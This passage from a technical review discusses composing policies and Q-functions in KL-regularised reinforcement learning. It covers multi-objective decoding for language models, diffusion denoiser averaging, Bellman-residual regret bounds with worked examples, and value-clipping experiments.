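The regret can be smaller still if the fine-tuned models differ only slightly. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the divergence between the token-level decoder and the correct product then shrinks with the fourth power of the difference between the models. The regret is τ times this divergence, so halving the difference cuts the regret to about a sixteenth. The disagreement term shrinks only with the square, so B falls to about a quarter. Kurennoy and colleagues suggest that KL-regularised fine-tuning may produce models this close, since the penalty keeps each one near the same reference. In that case, the regret from averaging would be much smaller than its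 bounds.

### How well does averaging work in language models?

Shi and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to be helpful, harmless or humorous. Their decoder combined the versions' next-token probabilities and chose the most likely token at each step. They compared this with averaging the models' parameters and with training a new model for every weighting of the objectives. With equal weights on all three objectives, combining probabilities gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging parameters. Combining probabilities did worse than retraining when the only objectives were harmlessness and humour, but generally did better on a summarisation task with quality and faithfulness as the objectives.

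A worse result for harmlessness and humour would make sense if those objectives conflict more. But all these comparisons measure reward without the KL penalty. A policy that moves further from the reference model can earn more reward than the optimal policy for the penalised objective, and Shi and colleagues note that they could not directly measure how far their decoder moved. The results therefore don't show how close either method came to the optimum.

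Carleton and colleagues tested the averaging of value functions more directly. They trained a small value model for each objective, used it to score the most likely next tokens, and adjusted the reference model's probabilities by the weighted average of the scores. They used 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with limits of 128 tokens for dialogue and 48 for summaries, and evaluated three responses to each of 100 prompts. Their method achieved better trade-offs between objectives than combining probabilities or averaging parameters, and matched or exceeded retraining.

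Another language model also compared pairs of responses, weighting helpfulness and harmlessness equally. The table shows how often it chose the response generated with the averaged value functions.

| Alternative | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Combined next-token probabilities | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Averaged parameters | 67.5% | 62% |
| One model that reads the weights in its prompt | 35.5% | 62% |

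Each figure comes from 100 prompts, judged in both orders, so 56.5% is not clearly different from an even split. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, with responses of up to 512 tokens, the averaged value functions won 52% of comparisons against a single value model that takes the weights as an input.

Two features of the design make it hard to treat the results as support for averaging. First, the researchers kept retraining each value model until it earned more reward on the test prompts than the alternatives, at a similar or lower KL divergence. This favours their method in any later comparison on those prompts. Second, their value models did better than conventional fine-tuning on most single objectives, so the advantage on combined objectives could come from better base policies rather than an accurate combination.

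*PoEM* covers larger numbers of tasks. It fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model separately on 20 rewards that a program can calculate, such as readability and vocabulary diversity. It then combined the resulting policies for mixtures of 2 to 16 rewards, and trained a model directly on each mixture for comparison. The composed policies recovered most of the reward gained by direct training. The remaining error was often comparable to the difference between two training runs on the same reward.

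The researchers had to strengthen the combination for some of these mixtures. Their training methods discarded the scale of each reward, so a model trained on a mixture moved about as far from the reference as a model trained on one reward. The average of many policies stays closer to the reference because their changes partly cancel. If 16 policies make equally large and unrelated changes, the average change is a quarter the size of each one. In theory this adjustment is unnecessary, because under a fixed KL penalty the optimal policy for an averaged reward should also stay closer to the reference.

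Running many models at once also takes substantial memory and computation as objectives are added, according to *Merge and Guide* (2025). The paper also reports that averaging the predictions of several value models gave relatively poor control over the trade-off between objectives, so its method merges the value models into one.

All these studies compare rewards or preferences rather than the value gap, and few studies have measured that gap directly. Kurennoy and colleagues calculated the exact error for invented policies with a vocabulary of four tokens and texts of 3 to 10 tokens. One step of their sampling correction removed 70% to 95% of the average error, and convergence was slowest when the policies strongly favoured a few tokens. They also calculated exact results for real fine-tuned models on 50 mathematics questions, but only for continuations of up to four tokens, with eight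 choices for each token. They note that the output probabilities are difficult to evaluate for complete responses. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also treats the exact next-token probabilities of a combined model as intractable, and guides the sampling with a function that is easier to compute.

### Image generators and robot policies

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in stages. At each stage, a network called a denoiser predicts the finished image from the noisy one. *PoEM* includes a formula for combining denoisers fine-tuned on different rewards. The correct denoiser for a weighted average of the rewards is the weighted average of the separate denoisers plus the correction

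σ² ∇ log Z(x)

Here x is the noisy image, σ is the amount of noise, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to x. −log Z is the K-policy disagreement term, applied to the models' probabilities for the finished image. The correction moves the noisy image towards regions where those probabilities are more similar across models. Averaging the denoisers leaves out this correction, just as averaging Q-functions leaves out later disagreement. The researchers accepted this approximation and tested it with 13 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, ten trained on image statistics such as colourfulness and three on learned reward models.

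Some robot policies use the same technique to generate movements. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) combines several of them by taking a weighted average of their denoising directions. These policies differ in their visual inputs or network design, not in their rewards. Because they all perform the same task, the results provide little evidence about how well a robot could combine two different tasks.

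## How can one check a composed value function before relying on it?

One can check a composed Q-function by measuring its Bellman residual on the composite task. This residual bounds both the value gap and the regret, however the agent obtained the Q-function, and it includes errors from both the composition formula and the learned networks. The earlier bounds instead depend on the formula and on the accuracy of the base Q-functions.

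### From the residual to a bound

Let Q be any candidate Q-function and V its soft value. Its residual is

Δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,a)

Rearranging gives Q = (r − Δ) + γE[V(s′)], the soft Bellman equation for a task with reward r − Δ. This equation has only one solution, so every candidate is exactly optimal for some reward. Adamczyk and colleagues take this fact from work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on inferring rewards from behaviour. For the average of two exact Q-functions, −Δ is the disagreement bonus γE[τd(s′)].

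The composite task therefore pays Δ more per step than a task the candidate solves perfectly. Adding a constant c to the reward on every step adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy. Since Δ always lies between its minimum and its maximum,

Q + min Δ/(1−γ) ≤ Q_opt ≤ Q + max Δ/(1−γ)

The composed policy earns Q under the reward r − Δ, so on the composite task it earns at least the left-hand side. Subtracting the two sides gives

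regret ≤ (max Δ − min Δ)/(1−γ)

Adamczyk and colleagues published the two-sided bound in 2023, and again in 2024 in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, in a slightly tighter form:

r(s,a) + γ( E[V(s′)] + min Δ/(1−γ) ) ≤ Q_opt(s,a) ≤ r(s,a) + γ( E[V(s′)] + max Δ/(1−γ) )

This version uses the actual residual for the first step and its extremes only from the second step on, which narrows the interval to γ times its original width.

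Computing the regret bound would have exposed the earlier failure, in which errors of about half a percent made an agent idle forever. The residual is 0.011 for working and −0.189 for idling, a spread of 0.2. At γ = 0.99, this spread allows a regret of up to 20, and the actual regret is 19.

### A fork the agent keeps returning to

Suppose an agent at a junction can either stay for a reward of 0.7 under both tasks or enter a fork for no reward. In the fork, going left gives a reward of 2 under task A, going right gives 2 under task B, and both lead back to the junction. The discount is 0.9 and the temperature is zero. The table shows the averaged Q-function for "A and B", its residual, and the bounds in their tighter form.

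| Action | Averaged Q | Residual | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the junction | 9.23 | 0 | 1.13 | 9.23 | 7.00 |
| Enter the fork | 9.47 | −0.90 | 0.47 | 8.57 | 6.57 |
| Left or right in the fork | 9.53 | 0 | 1.43 | 9.53 | 7.30 |

The composed policy enters the fork every time and earns 4.74 from the junction, while staying forever earns 7, so the regret is 2.26. The spread of the residual gives an upper bound of 9, which is barely informative because the averaged rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no policy could lose more than 10. The bound is loose because it allows for a residual of −0.9 on every step, whereas the composed policy encounters that residual only on every second step.

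A better calculation is to add the discounted sum of Δ along the policy's own path to Q, which gives the policy's return on the composite task, here 9.47 − 4.74 = 4.74. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove the same identity for evaluating a fixed policy. The largest residual is zero, so the optimal value is at most 9.47 and the regret is at most 4.74. Only the upper bound on the optimal value needs a search over all states and actions.

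Comparing states instead of actions also improves the lower bound on the optimum. Let m be the smallest signed change in any state's soft value when the composite task's Bellman equation is applied once to the candidate. Repeating the step changes each value by at least γm, then γ²m, and so on, so the optimal value of a state is at least V(s) + m/(1−γ). One step lowers the junction's value from 9.47 to 9.23 and leaves values in the fork unchanged. The junction's optimal value is therefore at least 7.00, which in this case is exact. The composed policy earns 4.74, so it loses at least 2.26. The same step also corrects the policy, because entering the fork now has a value of 8.57, less than the 9.23 for staying.

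The 2023 paper by Adamczyk and colleagues gives another lower bound, for tasks where every state has an action that leaves the agent in place. This bound is wrong as stated because the proof treats the KL penalty for always taking that action as zero. Suppose a single state has two equally likely reference actions. Both lead back to the same state, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With the candidate Q = 0, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a lower bound of 10 for the action with reward 1, but that action's true value is 6.58.

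### Why a constant residual does no harm

If the agent returns directly to the original fork after every choice, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, the averaged Q-function gives both actions a value of 13.9 instead of 10. The residual is −0.39 for both actions, so its minimum and maximum are equal. Both bounds therefore equal 10, and the limit on the regret is zero. A constant residual shifts all the values by the same amount, which leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged.

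Fujimoto and colleagues see the Bellman residual's insensitivity to constant errors as a weakness. A Q-function that is too high by 1 everywhere has a residual of size 1−γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If the errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, the average size of the residual is about 1, although the values are no less accurate. This weakness matters when the values themselves need to be accurate. If an agent only uses them to choose actions, the constant error doesn't affect its return, but the random errors may reduce it a lot.

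The argument assumes that the task never ends. If episodes can end, a constant residual favours longer or shorter episodes, just as an entropy bonus does, and the bounds need a correction. Adamczyk and colleagues correct only the final transition, which is not always enough. Suppose two forced moves with no reward lead to the end of an episode, γ = 0.9, and the candidate values are 1.9 and 1. Both residuals are −1, and the corrected formula gives the first move an upper bound of −8.1, although its true value is 0, because it keeps adding −1 for steps that never happen. Including a residual of zero for the steps after the end fixes this, because the minimum residual then cannot be above zero and the maximum cannot be below it.

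### What the test needs

The calculation needs the composite task's reward, its transition probabilities, and the largest and smallest values of Δ over all states and actions. In a small environment with known dynamics, this takes one sweep through the table, compared with hundreds to compute C\*.

In larger problems, the agent has only a sample of transitions. If the residuals are exact but the sample misses the largest or smallest one, the estimated interval is too narrow. Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-state example where every reward is zero. If the data contains only the transition from the first state to the second, a candidate that assigns C to the first state and C/γ to the second has zero residual on the data, but its value for the first state is wrong by C, which can be any number.

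They found the same problem in standard benchmarks. Networks trained to minimise the residual directly had smaller residuals but larger value errors than networks trained in the usual way, by repeatedly fitting targets from an older copy of the network. This happened even with a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated.

Adamczyk and colleagues calculate how many samples would make the estimated extremes reliable in a continuous space. The number grows as (LD/ε)^d, where d is the number of dimensions, D is the diameter of the space, L bounds how fast the residual changes, and ε is the permitted error. If LD/ε and d are both 10, 95% confidence takes about 30 billion uniformly drawn samples. Even then, the result covers only the region between the sampled points. With continuous actions, the number of sampled actions needed to estimate a soft value also grows exponentially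 with the effective horizon divided by the temperature.

Random dynamics cause the opposite error. The earlier action leads equally often to states worth 0 and 2. With a discount of 0.99 and an exactly correct candidate, the true residual is zero, but each sampled residual is either 0.99 or −0.99. Using the extremes of those samples gives a regret limit of 198 for a perfect Q-function. More data does not help, because a larger sample is more likely to include extreme noise. The agent has to average many outcomes of the same action, or learn a model of the dynamics and calculate the expectation from it.

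A sampled test can therefore be both too lenient and too strict, and the two errors need not cancel. It is most useful with deterministic dynamics, where each large residual is real and shows which transition to investigate.

### Using the bounds to keep training

If the composed policy isn't good enough, the agent can train on the composite task and use what it already knows to speed this up. Adamczyk and colleagues describe several ways to do so:

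- Hard clipping replaces any training target outside the bounds with the nearest bound.
- Soft clipping adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to how far the network's value lies outside the bounds.
- Test-time clipping leaves training alone and corrects the values only when the agent chooses an action.
- A warm start uses the composed Q-function as the initial guess.

Hard clipping does not change the final answer if the bounds are valid, because moving an estimate to the nearest valid bound can't take it further from the true value. It can also save many sweeps. In the repeating fork, bringing the error below 0.1 takes 44 sweeps when starting from zero and 35 when starting from the composed Q-function, while clipping to the two-sided bounds gives the exact answer after one sweep.

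An invalid bound is more dangerous than a bad starting point. In the earlier fork with prizes of 2 on the left and 3 on the right, the learned Q_A was too high by 1.5, so the maximum rule gave 3.5 for left. An agent that starts from this value will lower it to 2 after trying the left branch, but one that uses it as a lower bound in hard clipping will keep going left however long it trains.

The bounds also apply only to the optimal value. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) points out that an arbitrary policy's KL penalty can make its value negative even if no reward is negative. For example, a policy that always takes the same one of two actions, when the reference policy takes each with equal probability, incurs a KL penalty of τ log 2 at every step. An agent evaluating such a policy should not clip the policy's value to the range for the optimal value.

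### Experiments with clipping

Adamczyk and colleagues tested clipping in a deterministic 6×6 grid. One base task rewarded squares on the left side and the other rewarded squares along the bottom, and the composite task was "left or down". The grid contained a wall and a square that ended the episode with a penalty. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which fits a neural network to the ordinary Bellman equation, and averaged the results of 50 trials for each form of clipping. They applied only the lower bound, max(Q_left, Q_down), and treated the base Q-functions as exact.

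Soft clipping brought the network's values within the bound fastest and kept them there. Smaller violations of the bound generally went with higher rewards, except under test-time clipping, which earned high rewards with inaccurate Q-values. A practitioner who watched only the rewards might then remove the clipping and find that the network performs poorly without it.

They also report that warm starts sped up convergence in small grids, but they left a detailed study for later. They cite Mann and Choe's result that starting from an upper bound can provably help. One reason is that an agent tries actions it overvalues and then corrects its estimates, but it may never try actions it undervalues. This favours warm starts from the average or the minimum, which are never too low with exact base Q-functions, over those from the maximum.

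In the 2024 experiments, Adamczyk and colleagues calculated the two-sided bounds from the agent's own current Q-values, not from a composed Q-function, and updated them throughout training. They used randomly generated 7×7 mazes in which a move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. When the bounds were calculated using the true dynamics, clipping led to faster learning than the standard method at every learning rate they tried. Results were similar in 30×30 mazes.

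At high learning rates, the agent learned better if it skipped the ordinary update whenever clipping changed a value. An agent with exact bounds could keep the tightest bound it had found for each action, but an agent that estimated the dynamics from experience could not. Its estimated bounds were sometimes wrong, and keeping the tightest ones made the Q-values collapse to incorrect values. Using only the latest bounds avoided this.

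The results with neural networks were less clear. In the 2024 tests on three standard control problems (balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and driving a car up a hill), the researchers averaged 30 runs per method. They estimated the extremes of the residual from each training batch of between 64 and 512 transitions, so the estimated bounds could easily have missed the true extremes. Clipping sped up learning in some cases, but the best form of the penalty varied between problems, and the researchers conclude that the method needs further changes. Adamczyk and colleagues had earlier tested the car problem, with 20 runs per method and no entropy term, and found faster and more stable learning.

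### Later work on learned bounds

*Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Reboul and Halconruy, 2025) learns the bounds from stored data instead of deriving them from a candidate value function. The method estimates the dynamics from past episodes, then calculates a deliberately high and a deliberately low value for each state and action to allow for uncertainty in the data. A second agent clips its values to the upper bound and uses the gap between the bounds to decide how much to explore. The method guarantees that both bounds hold with high probability, but it is for ordinary reinforcement learning with small tables.

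In a ten-step task with three actions per state, the second agent lost less reward while learning as the number of stored episodes grew. The lower bound helped most when all the possible returns lay in a narrow range well above zero. Giving the second agent the stored transitions worked better still, and Reboul and Halconruy suggest their method for cases where the data is confidential and only the bounds can be shared. The guarantee also requires the stored episodes to cover every state, which one often can't assume with composed policies. They leave the extension to related but different tasks for future work, and expect its guarantees to depend on how much the tasks differ.

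Other recent papers use bounds in proofs about entropy-regularised learning. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that an agent learning from demonstrations can clip its value estimates to a range containing all the optimal values and still keep them optimistic, meaning at least as high as the optimal values. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) derives lower and upper bounds on the optimal soft Q-function of an image generator with discounting. The derivation uses the concavity of x^γ, which is also why the exact formula for "A or B" gives slightly low values under a discount.

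### The order of the checks

The checks that need no calculation can come first, starting with whether the dynamics are deterministic. If they are random, the log-sum-exp and maximum rules for "A or B" are no longer exact, and one can't measure residuals from single transitions.

The next thing to check is where the rewards of the base tasks differ. If they differ only at a shared set of terminal states, and the dynamics are deterministic with no discounting, then the composed value for "A or B" is exact and only the learning errors remain to be checked. Goal-wise Q-functions extend this to "and" and "not". If the rewards differ before the terminal states, the composed value may still be an upper or lower bound on the true value, but its error could be large.

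For an average, the third check is to measure how much the base policies disagree along the composed policy's own trajectories. This needs only the base Q-functions and a way to generate trajectories, such as running a simulator or, for a language model, sampling text. If the base Q-functions are exact, the discounted sum of τd along these trajectories bounds the value gap and the regret, so this check doesn't require searching the whole state space.

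Checking the residuals comes fourth because it also requires the composite task's reward, but it reveals learning errors that the disagreement term misses, such as an action that both base networks overvalue. The residuals along the composed policy's path show how far its return will differ from the prediction. Limiting the regret also requires checking for large positive residuals elsewhere, since these could mark opportunities that the policy is missing.

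The last check is to run the policy and compare its average return, minus the KL penalties, with the value the composed Q-function predicted. For an average or a minimum of exact Q-functions, the prediction is never below the optimal value, so the regret is at most the gap between the prediction and the return. For a maximum, the return should be at least the predicted value. If it is lower by more than chance would explain, the base Q-functions are inaccurate or the task differs from the one they were trained for. Detecting rare failures takes a long trial, since even 300 episodes without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1%.
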